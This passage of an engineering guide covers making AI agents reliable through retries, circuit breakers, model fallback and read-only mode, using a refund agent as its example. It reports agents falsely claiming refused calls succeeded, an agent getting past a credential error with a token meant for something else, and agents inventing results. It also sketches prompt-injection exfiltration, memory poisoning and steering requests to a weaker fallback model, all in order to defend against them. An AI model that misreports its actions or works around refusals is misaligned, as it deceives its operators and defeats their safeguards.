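Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested how much these precautions help by replaying recorded model responses against a small test system of alerts, tickets and case records, and losing or delaying the reply after each change had gone through. Three simpler set-ups each repeated the change in 66 of 100 trials, while the full design, with stable labels that the test system checked, never repeated it. In the other 34 trials, the simpler set-ups avoided a repeat only because the test system accepted the change from just one particular earlier state, so the second request no longer qualified. A payment service can use the same protection by issuing a refund only if the order's status is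 "not refunded".

Preventing duplicate changes did not show whether the original change had gone through. When Xu kept the labels but turned off the step that checks the test system after a failure, no changes were repeated, but every outcome the experiment recorded remained uncertain. With the check on, the design completed all of them. The refund agent's software should likewise check with the payment service whether the refund exists. If it does, the software records it. If it does not, the software can safely try again with the same key. If the service cannot confirm either way, a person should decide.

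The full design handled only about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest set-up, but its 42 a second on the Linux test machine was still far more than a retailer with 600 refunds a day needs. The record-keeping requirement caused a bigger problem. When Xu made the evidence log fail, the design left 75 of 100 actions unfinished instead of marking them complete without proof. Xu built both the agent software and the test system and used only 24 constructed cases, so the results show how the mechanism works but not how often real services lose replies.

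### How retries multiply

Even with keys, retries can overload a service that is already struggling. Suppose the agent tries a refund three times. For each try, the software around it contacts the gateway up to three times, and for each of those the gateway calls the payment service up to three times. If the payment service is down, one refund produces

3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls

If L layers each make r attempts, they produce r^L calls. With three layers making three attempts each, 100 refunds in a busy hour could send the payment service 2,700 calls, which may turn a short slowdown into a long outage. It is better to let only one layer retry, and the gateway is a good choice because it can apply the same policy to every copy of the agent.

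It is easy to overlook the model as one of these layers because nobody programmed it to retry. Several agents can make the problem worse by passing a task back and forth. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a small coordination flaw that makes agents repeatedly replan and hand over unclear tasks until their calls strain the system. A fixed limit on calls per job stops this even if the agents don't detect the loop.

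The gateway should also wait longer after each failure, which engineers call backoff, and make part of the delay random. A reasonable rule is

wait before retry n = a random time between 0 and min(30, 2ⁿ⁻¹) seconds

The longest possible wait is then 1 second before the first retry, 2 before the second and 4 before the third, up to a maximum of 30. Without the random part, a hundred calls that failed together would all be retried at the same time.

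A retry budget limits the number of retries, whereas backoff only spreads them out. With a 10% budget, the gateway may make at most 10 retries for every 100 first attempts, so a complete outage raises the number of calls by at most 10%. If all three layers retried, each with a 10% budget, the increase would be at most 1.1³ − 1, or about 33%. At 50 refunds an hour, the budget allows only five retries, which one bad minute could use up, so the retailer may want to add a small fixed minimum.

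### Circuit breakers

When a service keeps failing, it makes sense to stop calling it for a while. A circuit breaker, usually in the gateway, does this automatically. Its state names come from electrical circuits, where current flows when the circuit is closed. For refunds, the settings might be as follows.

| State | Calls to the payment service | When the state changes |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Go through as usual | Opens after five failures in a row |
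| Open | Fail at once, without reaching the service | Becomes half-open after 60 seconds |
| Half-open | Three trial calls go through; the rest fail at once | Closes if all three succeed, or opens again if one fails |

The breaker's settings should depend on how busy the service is. A large website might open the breaker when half of the last 20 calls fail, but at 50 refunds an hour the retailer takes 24 minutes to make 20 first attempts and about six minutes to make five.

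The breaker should count timeouts and internal errors but not ordinary refusals. Otherwise, five customers asking for more than the $200 limit could stop refunds for everyone. The breaker doesn't protect against a service that quickly returns wrong answers, because those calls appear to succeed.

While the breaker is open, the gateway should return a message that refunds are temporarily unavailable, along with what the agent may do instead, such as telling the customer that someone will follow up. A bare error message leaves the agent to find its own solution. The company can also switch to another vendor, but it should arrange that in advance.

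### How failures add up

Every extra tool that a job needs lowers the share of time when all of them work. If five tools each work 99.5% of the time and fail independently, multiplying their availabilities gives

0.995⁵ ≈ 0.975

so all five are available 97.5% of the time. In a 30-day month, each tool is down for 3.6 hours, while at least one of the five is down for nearly 18.

Real outages often overlap, because several services may depend on the same cloud company. If the five tools always failed together, all of them would be available 99.5% of the time. If their outages never overlapped, the figure would be exactly 97.5%, so assuming independence is close to assuming the worst case. The retailer can improve the figure by making fewer tools essential. If a refund can go ahead before the confirmation email is sent, it depends on only four tools and can proceed 98.0% of the time.

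Retries help when faults are brief. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of failing, allowing one retry reduces a call's chance of failing to 0.0025%, and five such calls all succeed about 99.99% of the time. But a retry two seconds into an hour-long outage will fail too.

Longer jobs give faults more chances to occur. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) injects faults into tool steps with a probability of up to 50% per step. Even at 10%, a job with five tool steps would have at least one fault 41% of the time.

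### Experiments with faulty tools

Agents notice error messages much more often than wrong answers. Kraishan ran 1,920 trials on 24 simulated tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. Agents recognised 91.3% of explicit errors as problems, but only 58.8% of plausible wrong values. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call succeeded, so some apparent detections may have been false alarms.

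Kraishan found that most single faults had little effect on the final state of the simulated system. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state 63.3% of the time, and the figures after a timeout, a renamed field or a wrong value were around 60%. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9%. Comparing final states can miss the harm from wrong values, however, because an agent can give a customer a false figure without changing any record.

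In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects. They gave nine models 400 tasks in a test called ToolMaze and made a chosen tool fail once or every time, with either an error or a believable wrong answer. They then repeated the faulty runs with a prompt that warned of tool failures and explained how to recover. The table shows the share of tasks that two of the models completed.

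| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | With the warning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | With the warning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 77% | – | 71% | – |
| One error | 49% | 76% | 60% | 65% |
| Lasting error | 27% | 40% | 30% | 43% |
| One wrong answer | 6% | 28% | 7% | 43% |
| Lasting wrong answer | 6% | 25% | 9% | 34% |

GPT-5.5 averaged 31% across the four kinds of fault, or 44% with the warning. Newer models may do better, but size alone did not help much with recovery. Among the six models with published weights, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 18 percentage points on fault-free tasks but only 5 on recovery. In Kraishan's trials, reasoning models recovered about as well as their ordinary counterparts, though they noticed fewer faults and changed their next action more often.

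The two studies seem to conflict on whether warnings help. Kraishan added a line asking agents to check that each result was what they expected, and it made no difference. Zhu and colleagues' warning was more specific, which may be why it worked better. But they gave it only in runs with a fault, so they could not measure how many false alarms it would cause when the tools work. A refund agent that treated every order record as suspect would send many ordinary requests to staff.

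Ordinary code can handle brief errors better than the agent's own judgement. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested five agents on 120 scenarios with 12 types of fault, and the agents passed between 77 and 105. The weakest agent handled three of ten timeouts correctly on its own, and all ten when software retried the call. Retries did not fix out-of-date data, because calling the tool again does not show that the first answer was old. The same agent passed three or four of those ten scenarios whichever remedy was used.

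The five agents handled empty results worst, passing an average of 4.2 out of 10. If the refund agent looks for earlier refunds and gets an empty list, either there were none or the search failed, so the tool should explicitly confirm each completed search. Before paying, the payment service should compare the refund with its own record of the original charge, in case the order system returns a wrong amount, such as $500 for a $50 kettle.

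Wrong answers can spread from one agent to others. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe partial failures that lead agents to invent results, which other agents then accept as true. Checking data where it enters the system protects all the agents.

A good score on a fault test may reveal little about how an agent handles wrong but plausible values. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), timeouts, server errors, rate limits and network errors make up 90% of the injected faults, and the listed fault types don't include plausible wrong values. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same fault and the same outcome even though a later call revealed the truth in only one of them. Recovery may therefore depend partly on what the agent happens to see next.

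### When an agent should find its own way round an error

Finding another route can help. In ToolMaze, models did best on tasks where a failed tool had direct substitutes, and worse on tasks with no alternative. But as the number of possible routes grew, they succeeded less often and made more unnecessary calls.

An agent that takes initiative can also correct a bad answer. When Mazumder and Lia asked five agents for India's current population, the tool returned a figure from the 2011 census. Three of the agents reported it as current. The agent running DeepSeek pointed out that it was old and added a United Nations estimate for 2024.

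But ToolMaze makes rerouting look safer than it is for payments. In its simulation, a call that returned an injected error never reached the tool, so retrying or using a substitute could not duplicate anything. In a live system, a refund that times out may already have gone through, and a second attempt could pay the customer twice. Zhu and colleagues also established in advance which tools were interchangeable. An agent in a live business has to guess which tools are interchangeable, and the substitute may skip a check that the usual tool applies.

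A refusal is riskier to work around, because it may be a deliberate safeguard. The PocketOS agent responded to a credential error by using a token meant for something else. A refund agent that cannot pay $300 might try two refunds of $150, so the payment service should apply its limit to the total refunded on an order. Weaker agents may claim that a refused call succeeded. One agent did this in Mazumder and Lia's test when a tool denied permission, while the agent running DeepSeek investigated over several steps and then reported the refusal.

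An agent need not stop at every refusal, because some are only formatting problems. Agents in Kraishan's trials usually coped with a renamed field, so it makes sense to let them correct a rejected request. The gateway can label each refusal "correct the request", "try later" or "not allowed". It can also let the agent look things up with other permitted tools, but block it from trying another way to make a payment until someone knows whether the first one went through.

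### The Salesloft Drift thefts

A compromised tool is hard to notice because it may keep working normally. In August 2025, attackers used access tokens stolen from one vendor, Salesloft, to take data from many of its customers. Salesloft's chat agent, Drift, answered visitors on companies' websites and connected to the companies' other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support messages.

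Between March and June, the attackers got into Salesloft's GitHub account, where it kept its code, according to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the vendor's security page. They then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens that connected Drift to customers' accounts. The published accounts do not say that anyone manipulated the chat agent's model, so a filter for hostile prompts would have made no difference.

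From 8 August until at least 18 August, the attackers exported large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems, according to Google's account in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

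Cutting off access took several steps:

- **20 August:** Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce.
- **27 August:** Salesforce disabled its connection to Drift.
- **28 August:** Salesforce disabled all other connections to Salesloft's products as a precaution. The same day, Google confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email product and used them to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It revoked those tokens too.
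- **5 September:** Salesloft took Drift offline, and brought it back on 16 September.

The first revocation was too narrow because Salesloft believed that only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce were at risk. Google later advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially stolen. Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens centrally by replacing its own client keys, but customers who had connected other services with ordinary keys had to revoke those keys themselves.

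The revocation also came too late for at least one customer. Cloudflare (2025), an internet services company, found that the attackers had logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August, studied it over several days, and copied the text of its support cases on 17 August in just over three minutes. Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare on 23 August. The stolen text included 104 access tokens for Cloudflare's own services. Revoking Drift's access could not cancel these tokens, so Cloudflare had to find and replace them separately.

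Salesforce's *Security Advisories* state that the problem did not come from a flaw in its core platform, and Google agrees. Salesforce accepted the calls because the tokens were valid, but tighter conditions on those tokens could have reduced the damage. Drift's legitimate calls came from a known set of internet addresses, so a rule refusing all others would have blocked the calls that investigators traced to outside addresses. Attackers with access to Drift's own cloud systems might have been able to send calls from there. Even then, they would probably have struggled to export every support case if the token had allowed access only to the few records a chat needed.

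Salesloft's other AI agents kept working after the connection was cut to contain the compromise, but the one that summarised deals had to use the last data copied from Salesforce, so its answers were stale. An agent in that position should at least show the date of its data.

In a similar case in November 2025, Salesforce revoked all tokens for apps made by another vendor, Gainsight, after suspicious activity, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The retailer can prepare by listing every credential outside companies hold for its systems and making sure its own staff can disable each one. Cloudflare itself disabled Drift's user account, so it didn't have to wait for Salesloft to secure its product.

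## When a model or vendor becomes unavailable: fallback

An agent can't work without its model, even if every tool is available. When the refund agent's model vendor has an outage, the retailer can still look up orders, pay refunds and send emails, but the agent can't decide which of these to do. A fallback is another way of doing the work when the usual model, tool or vendor is unavailable.

AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, an essay by the Amazon engineer Jacob Gabrielson, distinguishes four responses to a serious failure:

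- **Retry:** send the request again.
- **Proactive retry:** send the request several times at once and use the first answer.
- **Failover:** send the request to another copy of the same service.
- **Fallback:** get the same result by a different method.

Switching between two cloud companies that sell the retailer the same model is called failover, while switching to a different model is called fallback. The retailer could also run two models at once on every request. This avoids the switch but roughly doubles the model bill, and only one model should be able to issue refunds, or the customer may get two.

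### Four kinds of fallback

| Fallback | How it would handle the cracked kettle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Another model | A substitute reads the complaint and requests the refund | It makes different mistakes |
| Fixed-rule software | The customer ticks "arrived broken" on a form, and the software refunds any eligible order up to $50 | It cannot deal with unusual cases |
| People | An employee reads the complaint and pays the refund | They are slow |
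| Doing less | The website records the claim and promises an answer later | The customer waits |

Switching to another model preserves most of what the agent can do, including reading complaints in the customer's own words. Fixed-rule software cannot read such complaints, but prompt injection doesn't work on it. People can handle almost anything if there are enough of them. *When Microsoft went down, the phone picked up the slack* (Kerner, 2026) reports that businesses went back to the telephone when Microsoft's services failed in November 2026. The outage also disrupted companies that were not Microsoft's customers.

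Doing less means running only the parts of a service that still work. AWS's *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* suggests queuing changes while their database is down. The retailer could likewise queue refund claims until the model is available again. Urgent requests, such as cancelling an order that is about to ship, would still need a person.

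One agent may need several of these fallbacks. The retailer could let fixed-rule software pay small refunds, send large ones to staff and queue everything else. A circuit breaker in the gateway can trigger the switch to these fallbacks.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, customers around the world lost access to a model that Anthropic had released three days earlier. The model underlay both Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

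At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US export-control order barring all foreign nationals from both models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic cut off every customer because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic objected that older models could find the same software flaws.

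In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Simon Willison describes running a script that sent Fable a short message about once a minute. His access ended at 9:59 p.m., more than four and a half hours after the order arrived. He then received a 404 ("not found") error with instructions to use Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. A circuit breaker that counts only timeouts and internal errors would not count this error and would never open, so the gateway should switch to the fallback as soon as it receives a "model not available" error.

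Failover did not help because Amazon's cloud business revoked access for all users in all regions at Anthropic's request, according to a notice copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July. A refund agent that depended on Fable and had no fallback would have been down for 18 full days and missed about 10,800 refunds.

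Customers' accounts vary. Cosmic, which sells a content management system, says it moved every agent from Fable to Opus 4.8 automatically, with no downtime (Spiro, 2026, *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*). *Model Dependency Killed My Build Mid-Session*, on TheAutomate.io, describes an Australian developer who lost an afternoon but finished the work on Opus. A writer at a technology site had to stop a programming project because Opus was much less accurate at it, according to ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. These accounts come from a few people who chose to write about it, and Cosmic was advertising its product. Fable had also been available so briefly that few companies can have depended on it heavily. The same order against a year-old model would probably have done far more damage.

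In *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*, the research firm Gartner advises companies to choose a fallback according to the risk of each job instead of accepting the vendor's default substitute. It also recommends pausing any job that cannot tolerate lower quality or changes in safety behaviour or tool use. Cosmic's automatic switch makes sense for drafting web pages, which someone can correct, but it would be a poor rule for paying refunds.

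When Fable came back, Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' method but also flagged more harmless coding requests, which then went to Opus 4.8. Some users complained that coding had become more restricted, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Cosmic left its customers' agents on Opus unless the customers chose to switch back. This was sensible because a model that returns after three weeks also needs checking.

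### Why another model is not a drop-in part

Kondratiuk's *Fable 5 Went Dark Friday Night* is the most useful first-hand account. The morning after the withdrawal, Kondratiuk, a developer, used another vendor's model to run his most important workflow, which breaks a product specification into engineering tasks. He describes two failures.

His prompt failed first. He had shortened it over time because his usual model filled in the structure by itself, but the substitute produced vague, unstructured text from the same prompt. He spent about 20 minutes spelling out the output format and the rules for splitting tasks.

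The second failure was harder to notice. One step relied on a tool that fetched live data, but the substitute used a different format for tool calls, so the call did nothing and produced no error. The answer looked plausible but contained old data. Kondratiuk noticed only because he was looking for problems. If the same thing happened to the refund agent's search for earlier refunds, the agent could refund people twice.

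This was one person's test of one workflow, so it cannot show how often such failures happen. But both failures have an obvious mechanism, and neither would show up on a vendor's status page.

Error rates differ as well. *Claude Fable 5 vs Opus 4.8* (Bhat, 2026) reports that Fable 5 scored 80.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming tasks. Opus 4.8 therefore failed 30.8% of the tasks and Fable 5 failed 19.7%, so Opus 4.8 had over 50% more failures. The difference may be much smaller for refunds, which are easier than programming, but the retailer can find out only by testing the models on its own requests.

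Models also refuse different things. Anthropic explains in its help pages that Fable's safety checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request normally goes to an Opus model, but companies that connect their own software have to set this up themselves. Where switching is on, a customer could in principle choose which model handles his complaint by including text that triggers the block. If the substitute is easier to hijack, an attacker could reach it this way without waiting for an outage. The gateway and the payment service should therefore limit the substitute at least as strictly as the original model.

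### Qualifying a substitute in advance

Vendors routinely retire models on a planned date and rarely withdraw one suddenly. On 31 July 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that it would remove six models from Copilot, its coding assistant, on 1 September. One was Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the PocketOS deletion. Keeping a tested substitute also helps a company prepare for its next ordinary upgrade.

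The retailer could qualify a substitute in seven steps.

1. **List what depends on the model.** This includes test systems and any alias, a general name such as "latest" that may point to the model. Kondratiuk keeps a one-page file showing each workflow, its model, whether it can wait and when he last tested its fallback.
2. **Check the legal terms.** The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises reviewing promises to customers, data restrictions and industry rules before rerouting work. Anthropic kept Fable users' prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, for example, while Copilot's other Claude models kept none, according to GitHub (2026).
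3. **Replay past requests.** Engineers run perhaps 1,000 old complaints through the substitute in a test environment, with a dummy payment service, and adjust the prompt until the results are good enough. The set should include fraud, prompt injection and requests the agent ought to refuse.
4. **Check the tools' own logs.** For each answer that depends on a look-up, the order system should have a record of that look-up. This catches calls that silently did nothing.
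5. **Run it alongside the usual model.** The substitute receives live requests, and the software records the actions it proposes without carrying them out. Staff examine the cases where the two models disagree.
6. **Let it act with narrower permissions.** For example, it may refund up to $100 instead of $200, with a lower hourly limit.
7. **Repeat the tests** whenever the prompt, a tool or either model changes.

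Much of the fallback process is easier if companies keep prompts, permissions and tests outside the model. The product strategist Sara Landi Tortoli recommends this in LeadDev's *AI models can disappear overnight* (2026). She also advises companies to write tests for their own tasks, because public benchmarks give only a general idea of how well a model performs.

Narrower permissions are necessary because tests cannot rule out rare errors. If a substitute pays no wrong refunds in n test cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about

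3 / n

at the usual 95% level of confidence. After 1,000 clean tests, that is 0.3%, or six wrong refunds a day among 2,000 requests. With a $200 limit they could cost $1,200 a day, and with a $100 limit $600. The substitute will also probably take over on a bad day, when staff are busy and less likely to notice its mistakes.

If the substitute has its own identity, the payment service can enforce the lower limit, and nobody has to remember to change a setting during an outage. However, the lower limit sends more refunds to staff when they can least handle extra work. The retailer should therefore widen the substitute's permissions as evidence of its reliability builds up, preferably before an outage.

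Changing models halfway through a refund could lead to a second payment, so it is safer to change models between jobs. If a job has to continue on the new model, it should keep its original idempotency key.

### Shared causes of failure

A second model helps only if it works when the first one doesn't. Let p be the share of time each model is unavailable, and s the share when both are unavailable for the same reason. If their other failures are independent, both are unavailable for about

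s + (p − s)²

of the time. With p at 1% and no shared causes, this comes to 53 minutes a year. If just a tenth of each model's downtime has a shared cause, it rises to about nine and a half hours. Nearly all of that comes from the shared cause, so removing it does more good than adding a third model with the same weakness.

The choice of second model depends on what failed. The table adds three incidents to the Fable withdrawal. The first comes from Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026), which copied it from Anthropic's status page. The other two come from GitHub's *Incident with Copilot Availability* (2026) and *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026).

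| Date in 2026 | What happened | A second model that would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | A government order ended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Any other model, including Anthropic's |
| 16 June | About 10% of requests to Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models failed for 37 minutes | One from another vendor |
| 17 June | A faulty setting made most of Copilot's leading models unavailable for 69 minutes | One still listed in Copilot, or one reached without it |
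| 16 July | Errors on Fable 5 in Copilot peaked at 31% | Almost any other model in Copilot |

A company that had moved from Fable to Opus on 12 June would have been hit by the second incident four days later. Another fault affected several Claude models on 23 June, according to The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026). The third incident shows the risk of relying on a single gateway. If it fails, a company can't reach either of its two models, even if they come from different vendors.

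Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's database, discovered a shared cause of failure in its own network on 19 May 2026, when Google's automated systems wrongly suspended its account. Railway ran customers' software on Google's, Amazon's and its own machines, with redundant connections between them. The machines at Amazon and Railway's own sites kept running, but the service that told the network where to find each customer's program ran only at Google, according to Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026). The network had saved copies of these directions. When the copies expired, visitors to programs in every region got "not found" errors, although many of those programs were still running.

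Google restored access to the account at 22:29 UTC, ten minutes after Railway's engineers had identified the cause. The outage still lasted about eight hours, because disks, computers and networking each had to recover separately. (The report's times conflict slightly, since it puts the suspension at 22:20 and the first alarm at 22:10.)

Railway had tested whether the directory service could withstand the loss of machines and components, including under live traffic. Those tests could not reveal the problem because every machine in them belonged to the same Google account. Customers also couldn't retrieve their database backups during the outage because the dashboard and the programming interface were both down, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026). Google has not publicly explained the suspension.

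The retailer can look for similar weaknesses by listing everything its usual and fallback arrangements share, such as a cloud account, a login system or a gateway. Two American model vendors also share a government that can order both to cut off foreigners. An open-weight model, which a company can download and run on its own machines, avoids that dependence but requires hardware and people to maintain it. Changing both arrangements at once can also make both fail. AWS avoids making a change in more than one of its separate groups of data centres at a time, and the retailer should likewise not rewrite the instructions for both its models on the same afternoon.

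One Railway customer moved its business to Microsoft's cloud in an emergency. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have exit plans for outside technology services that support critical or important functions. They must identify alternatives, plan how to move the data and the work without disrupting the business, and test and review the plan. Their contracts must also provide an adequate transition period. The retailer is not a financial firm, but an exit plan would also be useful to it. It would still need a fallback, because a contract cannot guarantee a transition period when a government order takes effect immediately.

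### The case against fallback

Railway plans to keep Google only as a backup. Gabrielson's essay gives reasons to be wary of such backups and explains why Amazon almost never uses fallback in its own systems. *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* (2019), the blog post that announced the essay, traces the essay's ideas to an internal document from 2006.

His main example is an outage at Amazon's shop around 2001. The website had begun to show delivery times for every product, which it looked up in a supply-chain database. The database could not keep up, so engineers put a cache, a store of recent answers, on each web server. If a cache failed, its server would fall back to querying the database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, every server queried the database at once, and the database locked up. The whole website went down, and Amazon's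 warehouses stopped worldwide because they used the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only have seen pages with no delivery times.

Gabrielson draws several objections to fallback from cases like this. A fallback is hard to test realistically because real failures often involve many machines at once. It can fail too, and it can put extra load on a system already in trouble. Because it rarely runs, its faults may stay hidden for years, until the people who wrote it have forgotten how it works. It is also usually worse in some way than the normal method, since otherwise the company would use it all the time.

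The Fable withdrawal may have caused a small version of the overload problem by pushing users to Opus 4.8. The status history in IsDown (2026) shows errors on Opus 4.8 starting four minutes after Willison lost access to Fable. However, nobody has published a cause, and the same history lists at least one Anthropic incident on 23 of the 30 days to 16 June.

Engineers at DoorDash, the delivery company, are less strict. They find that fallbacks work well as a last resort, though usually with lower quality or speed. Gabrielson himself accepts that some fallbacks are necessary in the physical world. If an airport's display boards fail, for example, staff have to write flight times on whiteboards, even though this works poorly.

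His preferred remedy, making the main system more reliable, is also less available to a company that rents its model. Amazon can improve its own database, but the retailer's engineers could not have kept Fable running. He is right, though, to ask why a company doesn't use the more dependable option all the time. If an older model handles refunds nearly as well as the newest one and has a longer record of staying available, the retailer should probably make it the main model.

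Gabrielson recommends running the second path continuously to expose hidden faults. The retailer could send 5% of requests, or 100 a day, to its substitute even when the usual model works. After 30 days it would have 3,000 cases, and if staff checked them and found no wrong refunds, the upper estimate of the error rate would fall to 0.1%. Any change that broke the substitute's tool calls would show up within a day or so, while the usual model was handling the other 95% of requests. A 5% share is too small to test whether the second vendor can handle all the requests, so the retailer should occasionally send it everything for an hour.

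Another option is to have simpler software handle part of the work all the time. Suppose fixed-rule software handles every first claim of up to $50, which covers 360 of the day's 600 refunds. A model outage then affects only the other 240, and the 360 don't have to be switched to another system. Customers have to fill in a form for claims the software handles instead of writing a message, which some will dislike. Fixed-rule software could do little of a coding agent's job, so the realistic choices there are a second model in regular use or waiting for the first one to come back.

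## Read-only mode: letting an agent look but not change

In read-only mode, an agent can look up information, but every system it can reach rejects any request that would alter a business record, move money or send a message. A retailer might use this mode when it has just switched to an untested model, or suspects its agent of paying wrong refunds, but still wants the agent to answer questions about orders. Telling an agent to change nothing does not put it in read-only mode, because the systems would still carry out any change it requested.

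### Dry runs, test copies and drafts

People often confuse read-only mode with other arrangements that keep an agent's changes out of live systems. The table shows what happens under each arrangement when the refund agent requests a $50 refund for the cracked kettle.

| Arrangement | What happens to the request | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode | The payment service refuses it | The agent tells the customer it has paid |
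| Dry run | The payment service reports what it would have done, and pays nothing | The agent leaves out the dry-run setting, and the payment is real |
| Test copy | A dummy payment service records a payment, but no money moves | The agent has the address of the live service |
| Draft mode | The refund joins a list, and an employee pays or rejects it | The employee approves it without reading it |

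A dry run gives the least protection, because the agent still has permission to make changes and only a setting on each request stops it. The tool may also do more than its name suggests. The Prisma command that wiped a developer's live database in July 2026 was only supposed to compare two structures.

Test copies are useful for trying out changes but poor for answering customers, because a copy made in the morning does not show an order that shipped at noon. An agent is more useful in draft mode than in read-only mode because it still reads the complaint, checks the order and works out the refund. But the agent needs permission to write to the list of drafts, and the safeguard depends on the person who reviews them.

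### Hard cases

Suppose the order system emails a customer whenever someone opens his order. Even if the agent only looks up the order, the customer gets a message, so read-only mode should exclude this look-up until engineers turn the email off. The system can still log look-ups in read-only mode. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference page for web developers, allows a server to keep logs and statistics while handling a read-only request, provided the request does not trigger outside effects such as placing an order.

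Look-ups that change data caused problems long before AI agents. In May 2005 Google released a program that made web pages seem to load faster by fetching the page behind every link before the user clicked. Some of those links were labelled "delete this". Users of Backpack, an online organiser, reported that their pages were disappearing, according to Signal v. Noise's *Google Web Accelerator* (2005). Backpack showed an "are you sure?" prompt before deleting anything, but the prompt appeared in the user's browser and the program skipped it.

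By convention, a web request of the type called GET only retrieves information. A gateway could therefore enforce read-only mode by allowing GET requests and refusing the rest, but this could let some changes through and block some look-ups. Backpack deleted pages in response to GET requests, and MDN notes that only the application itself can guarantee that they change nothing. Some look-ups use POST, the type normally meant for submitting changes. In its read-only maintenance mode, GitLab, a platform for storing and releasing code, has to check for changes that GET requests might cause and allow some POST requests so that users can download code.

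A web request can also carry information out. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that opening a link sends the website the full address, and websites commonly log those addresses. If an attacker uses a hostile message to get the refund agent to open an address that ends with a customer's name and postcode, the attacker can read both in the log. The agent hasn't changed any records, but it has in effect sent a message, so read-only mode has to block such requests, for instance through network rules.

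Read-only mode permits heavy queries because they change nothing, yet one could slow the database enough to stop customers from placing orders. *SQL Query Engine* (2026) describes a system that turns ordinary questions into database queries and returns at most 50 rows by default, so that runaway queries don't exhaust memory. That cap limits what comes back, but the database may still have to sort ten million orders to find the 50. A time limit on each query protects the database better, as does sending the agent's queries to a copy of it.

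Some agents also write notes as they work. Notes that disappear at the end of a session are harmless enough, and the database system PostgreSQL similarly lets a read-only transaction write to temporary tables. Notes kept in memory for later sessions are riskier, because a customer's message could plant a false note that head office has approved double refunds, and the agent would read it once it could pay refunds again. The retailer should make lasting memory read-only too, or discard whatever the agent added to it.

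Finally, a change may already be queued when the agent enters read-only mode. If the retailer holds every refund for an hour, a refund that the agent requested at 1:55 p.m. goes out at 2:55, even if the agent entered read-only mode at 2:00. Blocking new requests does not affect those already queued, so the retailer has to decide separately what to do with them.

### Where to enforce it

Read-only mode can be enforced in much the same places as any other limit on scope, but some of those places have weaknesses specific to read-only mode.

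| Where the limit sits | Holds if the agent errs? | Holds if an attacker hijacks it? | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Usually | Not reliably | Any request that ignores the instruction |
| Tool list | Yes | Yes | A remaining tool that can make changes, such as a command line |
| Gateway | Yes | Yes | A key that works without the gateway |
| Token permission | Yes | Yes | A wider token that the agent can find |
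| Database role | Yes | Yes | Another account, or a stored function with wider permissions |
| Read replica | Yes | Yes | A credential for the original database |

A tool labeled read-only may still be able to make changes. Under the Model Context Protocol, the label is only a hint from the tool's developer, yet the agent's software may skip the confirmation prompt because of it. In a post, Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind the standard, warns that an untrusted tool can carry the label and still delete files, and advises developers to base guarantees on firmer controls. Even where a working read-only mode exists, few people seem to choose it. About 17% of users turn on the one GitHub offers.

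Databases can enforce the limit more firmly. PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION* page lists the commands a read-only transaction refuses, including those that insert, update or delete rows in ordinary tables and those that create, alter or drop anything. Engineers can make read-only the default for a whole session, but a single command can override that default for one transaction, and an agent that can send any command may be able to send that one. *SQL Query Engine* sets read-only mode on the connection and describes it as a hard boundary. That description is fair for a model that writes a deletion by mistake, but less so for a hijacked one. Datadog Security Labs found a flaw in one connector that tried to enforce read-only transactions itself.

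It is safer to give the agent a database role (an account with its own permissions) that was never granted write access, so the agent has no setting to override. Engineers should also check which stored functions the role can run, because some run with their owner's permissions and can change data that the role cannot.

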